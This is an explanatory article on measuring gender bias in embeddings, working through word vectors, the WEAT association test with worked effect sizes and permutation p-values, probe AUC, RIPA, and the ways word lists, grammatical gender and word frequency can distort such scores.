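# Measuring gender bias in embeddings with association tests and classifier AUC

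## Embeddings, gender association and two ways to measure it

An embedding is a list of numbers, learned from data, that represents a word, sentence, image, user or product. Search engines, recommender systems and language models use embeddings because a computer can calculate how close two lists of numbers are, which it cannot do with raw words or customers. Training places items that appear in similar contexts near one another. Where men and women appear in different contexts, the embeddings also reflect gender. For example, the embedding for "nurse" can end up nearer to "she" than to "he", although gender is not part of the definition of a nurse.

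Researchers commonly use two methods to measure gender association in embeddings. The first is an association test, such as the well-known Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of items are to male and to female terms. The second is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the embeddings, and to score its predictions by AUC. The two methods measure different things, although people sometimes report either result as "the gender bias" of an embedding.

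### From word counts to vectors

Linguists of the 1950s observed that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. The simplest embedding follows directly from that: go through a large body of text and count, for each word, which other words turn up within a few places of it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give these counts from Wikipedia:

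| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

Each row is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with three dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

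cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

A cosine of 1 means two word vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information". The calculation divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths because common words have larger counts and so longer vectors, which would otherwise make them look similar to everything.

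Practical embeddings are shorter and denser than a table of counts, usually with 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning alone. Word2vec, the software behind much of the early work on gender, learns them by prediction, without labelled data. It starts with random vectors and goes through the text. Whenever two words occur together, it moves their vectors closer and moves each away from the vectors of a few other words drawn at random. After many passes, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors.

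Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Later models such as ELMo and BERT produce contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. This difference matters a lot for gender, because a static vector for "engineer" can only encode what is typical of engineers in the training text, while a contextual one can also encode the gender of the engineer in the sentence.

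### How gender gets in

If "mother" and "nurse" often occur together, their vectors grow more similar, according to *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016). Gendered words and occupations show this pattern in the billion words of news text used to train ELMo. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted how often male pronouns (he, his, him) and female pronouns (she, her) occurred in that text with stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupation words.

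| | male pronouns | female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| stereotypically male occupations | 170,000 | 33,000 |
| stereotypically female occupations | 81,000 | 36,000 |

Male pronouns win in both rows, which is no surprise, since the text contains 5.3 million of them against 1.6 million female ones. The stereotype shows up in the proportions: about five to one for the male occupations and a little over two to one for the female ones. Treat each row as a vector with two entries and the cosine picks this up. The arrow for the male occupations has a cosine of 0.98 with the "male pronoun" axis and 0.19 with the "female pronoun" axis, a difference of 0.79. For the female occupations the difference is 0.51. Both groups lean male, one of them much less. (ELMo does not work on two-entry vectors, of course, but the arithmetic is the same one that association tests use.)

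Counts like these show only a correlation between text and stereotype. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the text changes. The researchers took twenty years of New York Times articles and estimated how much each article contributed to the association of science words with male terms and arts words with female terms. They then deleted the 10,000 articles with the largest estimated contributions, less than 1% of the corpus, and retrained word2vec. The WEAT effect size, which expresses the gap between science and arts words in standard deviations, fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Across their experiments, only 2 of 36 deletions of random articles changed a score significantly. Many of the articles that strengthened the association, including obituaries, described the work of male engineers and scientists. Some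 of the most influential ones contained synonyms of the test's science or arts words but none of the words themselves, so an article can also affect the association indirectly, through words that appear in similar contexts.

Embeddings outside language also pick up gender associations. A recommender system learns a podcast's vector from its listeners' behaviour, so if most of them are women, the vector may end up close to those of female users. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, examined a podcast recommendation model at Spotify and found significant gender association whether or not the model received users' gender as an input.

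### The gender direction of 2016

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made the problem widely known in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied a public word2vec embedding, trained on Google News text, that represents each word with 300 numbers. Researchers already knew that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The same arithmetic on "computer programmer" gave a vector near "homemaker".

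The analogy is memorable but somewhat weak as evidence. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the nearest word in such a calculation is usually one of the three input words or a variant of one, so programs have to explicitly exclude those. The geometry that Bolukbasi and colleagues found is stronger evidence. They took ten pairs such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. One direction, which they called the gender direction, accounted for far more than any other. A word's lean is its projection onto this direction, meaning how far its vector extends along it.

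Along the simpler line from "he" to "she", occupations fell in a familiar order, with homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the female end and maestro, skipper and protege at the male end. Crowd workers in the United States rated the same occupations for stereotype, and their ratings correlated with the projections at 0.51. A GloVe embedding of web text put the occupations in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81, so the result was not specific to one corpus or algorithm. The average lean was modest, with a mean absolute cosine with the gender direction of 0.08 across 327 occupations, compared with about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions. Which way the words lean is better evidence than how far they lean.

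Simply counting word pairs would have missed some of these gender associations. "Male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to the female side, because the other words that appear near "nurse" outweigh that phrase.

A single direction was no longer enough to capture gender in ELMo. Zhao and colleagues swapped the gendered words in 400 sentences and analysed how the vectors of the occupation words changed. They found two main components, one of which seemed to follow the gender in the surrounding sentence and the other the gender typical of the occupation.

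### Two questions

Suppose that a company wants to know whether its embeddings have a gender problem. It could mean either of the following.

Association tests measure whether stereotyped items lean towards one gender. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced one such test, WEAT, in 2017. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) notes that they did so without constructing a gender direction. WEAT uses two target sets, such as career words and family words, and two attribute sets, such as male words and female words. Each target item's association score is its mean cosine with the male set minus its mean cosine with the female set, and WEAT compares the scores of the two target sets.

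**Decodability** is the extent to which gender can be predicted from the vectors. A probe measures it by testing how well a classifier can recover each vector's gender label, such as the gender of the user the vector represents. Gender can be decodable without any stereotype being involved.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a classifier can recover gender from an embedding without relying on stereotypes. They trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the ELMo vector of the occupation word, such as "engineer" in a sentence about an engineer going back to her home. For every sentence they added a copy with the genders swapped, so each occupation appeared equally often with men and with women and stereotypes could not help the classifier. It was still right for 95.1% of the male cases and 80.6% of the female ones, though the evaluation set was small, with 62 sentences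 before swapping. Gender should be largely decodable here, because a model has to connect "engineer" with "her" to interpret the sentence correctly, but the lower accuracy for female cases is harder to justify.

### Counting pairs: what AUC means

Accuracy depends on the cutoff between "male" and "female" predictions. AUC, short for area under the curve, avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a probe might give each person a score, higher for "more likely male", with three men getting 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three women getting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. To compute the AUC, we form every pair of one man and one woman and check whether the man has the higher score.

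| | woman, 0.6 | woman, 0.3 | woman, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, 0.9 | correct | correct | correct |
| man, 0.7 | correct | correct | correct |
| man, 0.4 | wrong | correct | correct |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. Classifier AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scoring gives about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe still distinguishes the groups but ranks them in reverse order.

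With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe classifies four of the six people correctly, an accuracy of 67%. With a cut-off of 0.35, it classifies five correctly. The AUC is 0.89 in both cases. Doubling every score would not change the AUC either, because the scores would stay in the same order.

AUC varies with the test data, so a score means little without a description of that data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of detecting bias in the internal vectors of language models, reports an AUC of 1.0 on counterfactual test material but only 0.55 to 0.75 under realistic conditions.

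### Bias in the vectors and bias in behaviour

WEAT and classifier AUC are intrinsic measures when computed from embeddings alone. An extrinsic measure comes from the behaviour of a system that uses the embeddings. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, illustrate the difference with a program that filters job applications. Qualified women lose out if the program passes a smaller share of them than of qualified men, but the consequences are unclear if male names in its embeddings lie nearer to career words and female names nearer to family words.

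Other extrinsic measures follow the same pattern. For coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, Zhao and colleagues tested a system with ELMo vectors on sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. On sentences where grammar gave no help, the system scored 79.1 out of 100 when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 49.5 when it did not. For hate speech detection, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compare both false alarms, which censor harmless posts, and misses, which let abuse through. They also observe that research on debiasing embeddings assumed that less bias in the vectors means less bias in the application, and that they knew of no earlier work confirming this.

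Some studies report both kinds of measure. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six language models rate how well jobs suited candidates who differed only in stated gender or race. Job advertisements full of words like "competitive" lowered the ratings of female candidates, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.309. Like AUC, this statistic comes from counting pairs, and 0.309 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65. They also report WEAT effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. The two results point in the same direction, but agreement in a single study cannot show that one measure predicts the other.

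Biased behaviour does not always follow the stereotype. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open language model OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Except in heavily male-dominated jobs, the model made the workers female more often than would be expected from US labour statistics, and every stage of training after the first raised the odds of a female character further above those of the base model. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the output is compared with equal shares of men and women, the labour force or the stereotype.

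The harms also differ. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly. Unequal error rates fall into this category when the errors deprive people of something, as with the rejected applicants. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, ignores it or stereotypes it. If a recommender steers women towards one genre of podcast because they are women, Beattie and colleagues would count the stereotyping itself as harm, even though nobody is denied a job. Extrinsic measures can capture either kind of harm, but Orgad and Belinkov argue that intrinsic measures can quantify only representational harm, and only in some cases.

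### The assumption of two groups

Nearly all of this work divides people into male and female, sometimes because of the data available. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, coded gender as binary because the labour statistics they used for comparison do. The methods of Beattie and colleagues apply to any attribute with two values.

The arithmetic of an association score also assumes two genders. The score subtracts a word's closeness to one set of terms from its closeness to another, so a word close to both male and female terms and a word far from both can each score zero. It can only place nonbinary people somewhere between male and female, which misdescribes them. Analysts also usually exclude users whose recorded gender is neither "male" nor "female" before training a probe, and the AUC then contains no information about how the embeddings represent those users. Orgad and Belinkov expect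 that research covering nonbinary genders will need new methods. An analyst with labels for three or more groups can at least compute an AUC for each pair, though the estimate will be rough if one group has only a few dozen members.

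## Running a Word Embedding Association Test

A WEAT takes an embedding and four lists of words, and produces an effect size and a p-value. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), adapted the method from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to measure implicit bias in people. Most of WEAT's odd-looking features, such as the need for two pairs of lists, come from the IAT.

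### The experiment behind the test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, explained the idea behind association tests with a thought experiment. A person has to say "hello" to every male face and "goodbye" to every female face, as fast as possible, while male and female names appear between the faces. This is easy if male names also call for "hello" and female names for "goodbye", but much harder if the names follow the opposite rule.

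The IAT uses two response keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. People respond faster when they already associate the categories that share a key, and the test measures this difference in speed. With 32 participants, the difference for flowers and insects was 1.35 standard deviations. Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002), in *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site*, put such tests online, where visitors completed more than 600,000 tasks in about eighteen months. On average, visitors linked male terms with science and career, and female terms with liberal arts and family.

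*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji, 2005) describes the IAT as measuring the relative strengths of four associations, for example male–career, male–family, female–career and female–family. A strong link between women and family can therefore produce the same result as a strong link between men and careers.

WEAT keeps this structure but replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, so a pair of words that a person would respond to quickly should have a high cosine in the embedding. Because WEAT has no participants, its statistics have a different meaning.

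### Choosing the words

In a test of gender bias about careers and family, X contains the career words, Y the family words, A the male words and B the female words. X and Y should be the same size because the standard p-value formula assumes they are.

Each set needs several words. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out that most words have more than one meaning, so comparing single words is noisy. Using several words averages out some of that noise. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, give eight words per set as the minimum for representing a concept.

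The analyst should choose the word lists before looking at scores, because it is easy to find words that produce a desired result. Caliskan and colleagues took every list from an existing psychological study, so they could not choose words to suit their hypothesis.

Some words will be missing or unusable. Caliskan and colleagues dropped names that were too rare in the training text and deleted the same number of names at random from the opposing list. Wolfe and colleagues found that a few test words had all-zero vectors in embeddings of nineteenth-century books. Such a vector has no direction and therefore no cosine, so they replaced "symphony" with "music" and "calculus" with "calculation". *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) had to change some of the lists because certain words had no meaningful Dutch equivalent.

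### From cosines to an effect size

Written as a formula, the association score of a word w is:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose "salary" has cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22 with "he", "man" and "son", and of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.10 with "she", "woman" and "daughter". The means are 0.26 and 0.14, and the association score is their difference, 0.12. The score is positive when a word is closer to the male words and negative when it is closer to the female words.

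Here are invented scores for eight words, four in each target set:

| career words (X) | score | family words (Y) | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.12 | home | −0.06 |
| office | 0.08 | wedding | −0.10 |
| business | 0.10 | cousins | 0.04 |
| executive | 0.02 | children | −0.08 |

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y:

S = 0.32 − (−0.20) = 0.52

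Some descriptions, including *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), use the difference between the means instead. When the sets are of equal size, this is the difference between the sums divided by the size of one set, so the p-value is the same. Here the means are 0.08 and −0.05, a difference of 0.13.

The effect size expresses that difference in standard deviations, taken over all the target words together:

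d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / (standard deviation of the scores over X and Y)

The mean of all eight scores is 0.015, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.051. Dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of about 0.080. The effect size is 0.13 divided by the unrounded standard deviation, or about 1.63.

Many programs divide by seven instead of eight, which gives the sample standard deviation. Here it is about 0.085, which lowers the effect size to 1.52. Caliskan and colleagues used the sample version, as did Brunet and colleagues in their study of New York Times articles. The choice makes little difference for long lists, but with eight words it changes the first decimal, so a report should state which version it used.

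An effect size of 1.63 is close to the maximum. With the population standard deviation and two sets of equal size, d can never exceed 2, because the gap between the sets is itself part of the spread:

variance of all scores = average variance within the sets + (gap / 2)²

The standard deviation is therefore at least half the gap, and equals it only when all the words within each set have the same score. In the example, the variance within the sets averages 0.00215 and the gap contributes 0.065², or about 0.00423, two thirds of the total. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum effect size is slightly below 2, at 1.87 for eight target words and 1.94 for sixteen.

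Unlike WEAT's effect size, the usual version of Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit. For these eight words, it would be about 2.43. Psychologists' conventional labels for Cohen's d (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) do not apply to WEAT.

### The permutation test

An effect size can be large by chance, especially when the test uses few words. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) adds a permutation test because the measured effect might be an artefact of how the vectors happen to lie in the space. The permutation test checks how often an arbitrary division of the same words produces an equally large gap.

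There are 70 ways to divide the eight words into a group X and a group Y of four words each. The test recomputes S for each division. The association scores of the individual words stay the same because the male and female words do not change.

The real division has S = 0.52. Only one division gives a larger S. It swaps "executive", at 0.02, for "cousins", at 0.04, which puts the four highest scores in one group and raises S to 0.56. The next largest value after the real division's is 0.44, so two divisions, counting the real one, have an S of at least 0.52.

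Caliskan and colleagues define the p-value as the share of divisions with a strictly larger statistic, which is 1/70, or 0.014. May and colleagues (2019), in the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, count ties as well, which gives 2/70, or 0.029. Counting ties is the better choice. The real division is one of the 70, and under the strict rule it would get a p-value of exactly zero whenever it came out on top. (Software should allow a tiny tolerance when it checks for ties, since rounding errors can make two equal sums differ in the sixteenth decimal.)

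Both figures are one-sided because they count only divisions in which X leans more male than Y. This is fine if the analyst predicted the direction beforehand. Otherwise, large negative values of S should count too. Exchanging the two groups in any division reverses the sign of S, so the two-sided test doubles the p-value to 4/70, or 0.057. With these eight words, the one-sided p-value is below the customary 0.05 and the two-sided p-value is above it, and readers may not know which test the analyst chose.

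The number of divisions grows quickly with the size of the sets. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, and a computer can check every one. Two sets of 25 allow more than 100 trillion, so the analyst must sample them at random. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* used 100,000 random draws. May and colleagues compute the exact answer when there are at most 100,000 divisions. Above that, they draw 99,999 and count one extra as if it had matched the real statistic, so their p-value cannot fall below 1 in 100,000.

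According to May and colleagues, Caliskan and colleagues estimated the p-value by drawing 100,000 divisions, fitting a normal curve to the resulting statistics and reading the p-value off its tail. This let them report a p-value of one in ten million for flowers and insects, which they could not have obtained by counting results among 100,000 draws. For the eight-word example, a normal curve gives a p-value of about 0.016.

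One sentence in the 2017 paper describes shuffling the attribute words, but the paper's formula for the test shuffles the target words. The software in R-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024) follows the formula and keeps the attribute words fixed.

### The gender results of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on a public GloVe embedding, which represents each word with 300 numbers and was trained on 840 billion words of web text. GloVe is an old method and the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the word lists many times. Three of the tests concerned gender, and each set in them had eight words.

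| target sets (X / Y) | attribute sets (A / B) | WEAT effect size | p-value, rounded up | effect size in people (IAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male names (John, Paul, Mike) / female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa) | career (executive, salary, office) / family (home, parents, wedding) | 1.81 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| maths (algebra, geometry, calculus) / arts (poetry, literature, sculpture) | male terms (man, boy, he) / female terms (woman, girl, she) | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
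| science (physics, chemistry, Einstein) / arts (poetry, Shakespeare, dance) | male terms (brother, father, he) / female terms (sister, mother, she) | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

All three associations ran in the stereotypical direction, as they do in people, but the test with the largest effect in the embedding had the smallest effect in people. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because an IAT measures variation among people while a WEAT measures variation among words.

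In the career test the names are the targets, and the career and family words are the attributes, the reverse of the eight-word example. Exchanging the roles leaves the difference between the means unchanged, because either way it combines the same four average cosines:

(X with A) − (X with B) − (Y with A) + (Y with B)

Using the names as targets changes the standard deviation, which then describes the spread among names instead of among career and family words. The permutation test also changes, because it now shuffles names. Two analysts with identical lists can therefore get different effect sizes and p-values if they choose different lists as the targets.

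Wolfe and colleagues reran the tests and published the four averages for each. Male names had a mean cosine of 0.18 with career words and 0.16 with family words, while female names had 0.09 and 0.23. Most of the effect comes from female names being closer to family words than to career words, since male names are about equally close to both. In the maths and arts test, the averages barely differ between male and female terms. Maths words had a mean cosine of 0.10 with male terms and 0.09 with female terms, and arts words had 0.23 and 0.24. The effect size still exceeds 1 because the association scores vary so little from word to word that even a small gap is large relative to that variation.

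Caliskan and colleagues also scored words one at a time, with a method they called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. It divides a word's association score by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. For 50 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. For 50 names that both men and women use, the correlation with census data was 0.84. At least for these words, the scores closely followed real differences in the population, so a gendered score does not by itself mean that the embedding exaggerates those differences.

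### What the p-value tests

The null hypothesis is that the two target sets do not differ in their relative similarity to the attribute sets. If it were true, the labels "career" and "family" would be unrelated to the scores, and the real division of the target words would typically separate the scores no better than a random division. A small p-value means that few divisions separate the scores as well as the real one does. It is not the probability that the embedding is unbiased, and it does not measure how strong the bias is.

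The normal-curve version makes this easy to see. Let N be the total number of target words and s the sample standard deviation of their scores. Across random divisions, the difference between the two means averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2s/√N. Dividing the observed difference by that figure gives its distance from zero on the normal curve:

z = d × √N / 2

The p-value depends only on the effect size and the number of target words. For an effect size of 0.5, 16 target words give a z of 1 and a p-value of 0.16, while 200 target words give a z of 3.5 and a p-value of 0.0002. The second p-value is smaller only because the word lists are longer, since the association is equally strong in both cases.

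The formula closely matches the published results. For 16 target words, z is twice the effect size, so the maths test has a z of 2.12 and a p-value of 0.017, compared with the 0.018 that Caliskan and colleagues reported. A p-value calculated this way depends only on the effect size and the number of words, so it adds no further information about the embedding.

The p-value is also weak evidence about anything beyond the chosen words. In an ordinary IAT, a small p-value suggests that the result would hold for other people from the same population. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that with an embedding, there is no way to observe variation between subjects or between trials. The researchers picked the target words deliberately, so they are not a random sample of career vocabulary. The male and female words stay fixed, so the test does not account for how other gender words might change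 the result.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, object that the p-value ignores the training text. An association between "nurse" and "she" is unlikely to be a fluke if the words occur near each other thousands of times, but it could easily be one if they do so only three times. The permutation test treats both cases alike because it uses only the vectors, which do not contain those counts.

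A bootstrap interval is a useful addition because it estimates the size of the difference in mean cosines. The R-universe software randomly resamples all four word lists with replacement and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval. This accounts for the choice of both gender words and target words, but not for words that were never on the lists.

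Analysts who run many tests should also correct for multiple comparisons. May and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method. With three tests and a significance level of 0.05, this method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2, and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All three gender results from 2017 pass.

### Scoring single words with RIPA

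WEAT compares sets of words, and it does not give a useful effect size when each target set contains just one word. The standard deviation of the two words' scores is then exactly half the gap between them, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap, unless the scores are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA), which scores each word individually.

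RIPA reuses the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, the first principal component of the differences between paired words such as man–woman, and scales it to length 1. Every pair must run in the same order. The RIPA of a word is the inner product of its vector w with that direction b:

RIPA(w) = w · b

With a single pair, b is the difference between the two vectors, divided by the length of that difference. The sign of the score shows which way the word leans, and the score's absolute value is at most the length of the word's vector.

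The association score in WEAT is a close relative. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit, shows this in a few lines. If every vector has length 1, a cosine is an inner product, and the average of several inner products is the inner product with the average vector. Hence:

s(w, A, B) = w · (mean vector of A − mean vector of B)

WEAT contains a gender direction, running from the average female word to the average male word, though nobody has to construct it beforehand. In practice, RIPA differs from WEAT mainly because it needs paired words and keeps the original lengths of the vectors, which cosine similarity discards.

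Keeping the lengths allows a comparison with the training text. For word2vec embeddings, under idealised conditions, Ethayarajh and colleagues derive that the RIPA of a word for the pair man–woman is proportional to

log [ p(w | man) / p(w | woman) ]

where p(w | man) is the probability of finding w near "man". An analyst can estimate this ratio from word counts and check whether training has strengthened the association.

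Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in Wikipedia text with those in word2vec vectors trained on it. "Nurse" scored −0.190 in the text and −1.047 in the embedding, where negative means female. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in both. Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average strength of association, regardless of direction, rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. Across 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it stayed about the same, at 0.125 and 0.119. They attribute the increase for stereotyped words to the indirect effect of shared neighbours. The figures for the text depend on estimated constants, so the contrast between stereotyped and neutral words is more reliable than any individual value.

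RIPA is better for questions about individual words, such as which job titles in a search index lean most towards one gender, and for comparing an embedding with its training text. It suits word2vec and GloVe if the vectors have not been rescaled to length 1. WEAT is more convenient for testing a hypothesis about two groups of words, and it can use lists that do not form natural pairs, such as male and female first names.

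Researchers disagree about how much the choice of word pair matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that replacing man–woman with king–queen would hardly affect the scores, as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) warns that the choice can have significant effects. That study calculated RIPA for every pairing of the female and male words in its tests, across ten trained embeddings, and reported the minimum, median and maximum for each word. This is sensible, particularly since RIPA has no significance test. The range shows whether a job title leans male with some pairs and female with others, which a single average would hide.

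## How association scores mislead and how to check them

A WEAT can mislead even when the analyst follows every step correctly. The result can change with the words in the lists, how often they occur in the training text and how much their scores vary within each set, even if the stereotype stays the same. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that no standard exists for the evidence a bias measure needs before people trust it, so analysts have to check their own results.

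### Different words, different answers

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested how much the choice of gender words affects measured bias. Using word2vec vectors trained on Google News, they scored 320 occupations with each of ten gender pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and gal–guy, one pair at a time. If the scores reflected a stable stereotype, switching to another reasonable pair would rarely move an occupation from the male side to the female side.

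Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs. Agreement between the pairs was 0.45 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the whole vocabulary. Small changes to the target word could also reverse the lean. With the she–he pair, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

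RIPA did no better, with a kappa of 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing man–woman with king–queen reversed the direction of the measured bias for 91 of the 320 occupations, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected this swap to hardly affect RIPA.

Subtracting "he" from "she" and "man" from "woman" gives two different gender directions. Across the ten pairs, these directions have an average cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. That is very close for vectors with 300 numbers, since random directions have an average cosine of about 0. But most occupations lean only slightly towards either gender, so turning the gender direction by 60 degrees can easily change the sign of their association scores.

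The experiment is a harsh test because it uses a single pair at a time. Averaging over eight male and eight female words should give steadier scores, but full lists can still disagree. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography, then measured how close several published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists agreed for romance but varied so widely for history and biography that the two genres looked alike or very different depending on the list.

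Some word lists contain words that can produce the expected association even when the embedding is unbiased. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which refer to women by definition. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which may occur more often near the names of some groups for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Seven of the 18 papers reused lists from earlier bias research, but earlier use does not show that the words suit a new corpus.

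Ethayarajh and colleagues show that an analyst could reverse a test's result by changing the attribute words. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the only attribute words, "door" scores as more male than "curtain", but with "man" and "woman" it scores as more female. Both tests give the maximum effect size of 2, as any test with one word per set must unless the scores tie. The researchers also report p-values of 0, but two target words can be divided in only two ways, so the strict p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. A test this small shouldn't be used in practice, but it shows that a large effect size and a low p-value don't guarantee that the words were well chosen.

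A useful check is to score words whose gender is known. If a set of gender words scores "hen" as male, its score for "engineer" is weak evidence of bias. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on animal words such as "lioness" and "bull", and the agreement between WEAT's word scores and the correct gender averaged only 0.42.

### Grammatical gender in translated lists

Translating the lists adds another problem in languages such as Spanish and German, where every noun has a grammatical gender. Articles and adjectives have to match that gender, so feminine nouns, even those for objects, appear next to many of the same words as nouns for women.

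McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, measured the effect of grammatical gender on association scores, using film and television subtitles in four languages. They first ran the usual test of career and family words, then tested nouns for everyday objects, such as the sun and the moon, that have opposite grammatical genders in German and Spanish.

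| | career / family | masculine / feminine objects |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6 | – |
| Dutch | 1.0 | – |
| German | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Grammatical gender alone produced an effect size close to the maximum. The career–family difference disappeared among masculine nouns in both German and Spanish. It was larger among feminine nouns.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that nearly all the nouns for science, maths and art in an existing Spanish translation of the WEAT lists were grammatically feminine, including *ciencia*, *geometría*, *escultura* and *novela*. These nouns therefore lean towards the female words, and a set with a few more masculine nouns than the other would look more male for that reason alone. The names were also a problem, since "Amy" is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class, which the original test did not intend.

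Analysts can balance the two target sets by including equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns in each. Occupations need more care because, as *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) notes, most have several forms with different vectors. Analysts can also lemmatise the training text, replacing each word with its dictionary form. McCurdy and Serbetçi removed most of the grammatical effect this way, but the method requires retraining the embedding, so the result describes the new embedding instead of the one in use.

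### How word frequency shifts the scores

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT can find a gender association where the training text has none. Word2vec and GloVe learn vectors whose inner products reflect how often words occur together. Under idealised conditions, a word with no gender association in the text has the same inner product with "he" as with "she". WEAT uses cosines, though, which also depend on the lengths of the vectors:

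s(w) = (1 / |w|) × (w · he / |he| − w · she / |she|)

The length of a word's vector depends on how frequent the word is. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and an inner product of 1.2 with both "he" and "she". If the vector for "he" has length 3 and the vector for "she" has length 2.5, the cosines are 0.20 and 0.24. The word gets a score of −0.04 and appears to lean female only because the pronouns differ in frequency.

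Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but their derivation shows only that the score can be wrong. The error could just as well hide a real association as create a false one. They also suggest that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common. In English Wikipedia, however, "man" occurs nearly twice as often as "woman", and "he" occurs 11.8 million times, compared with 3.5 million for "she".

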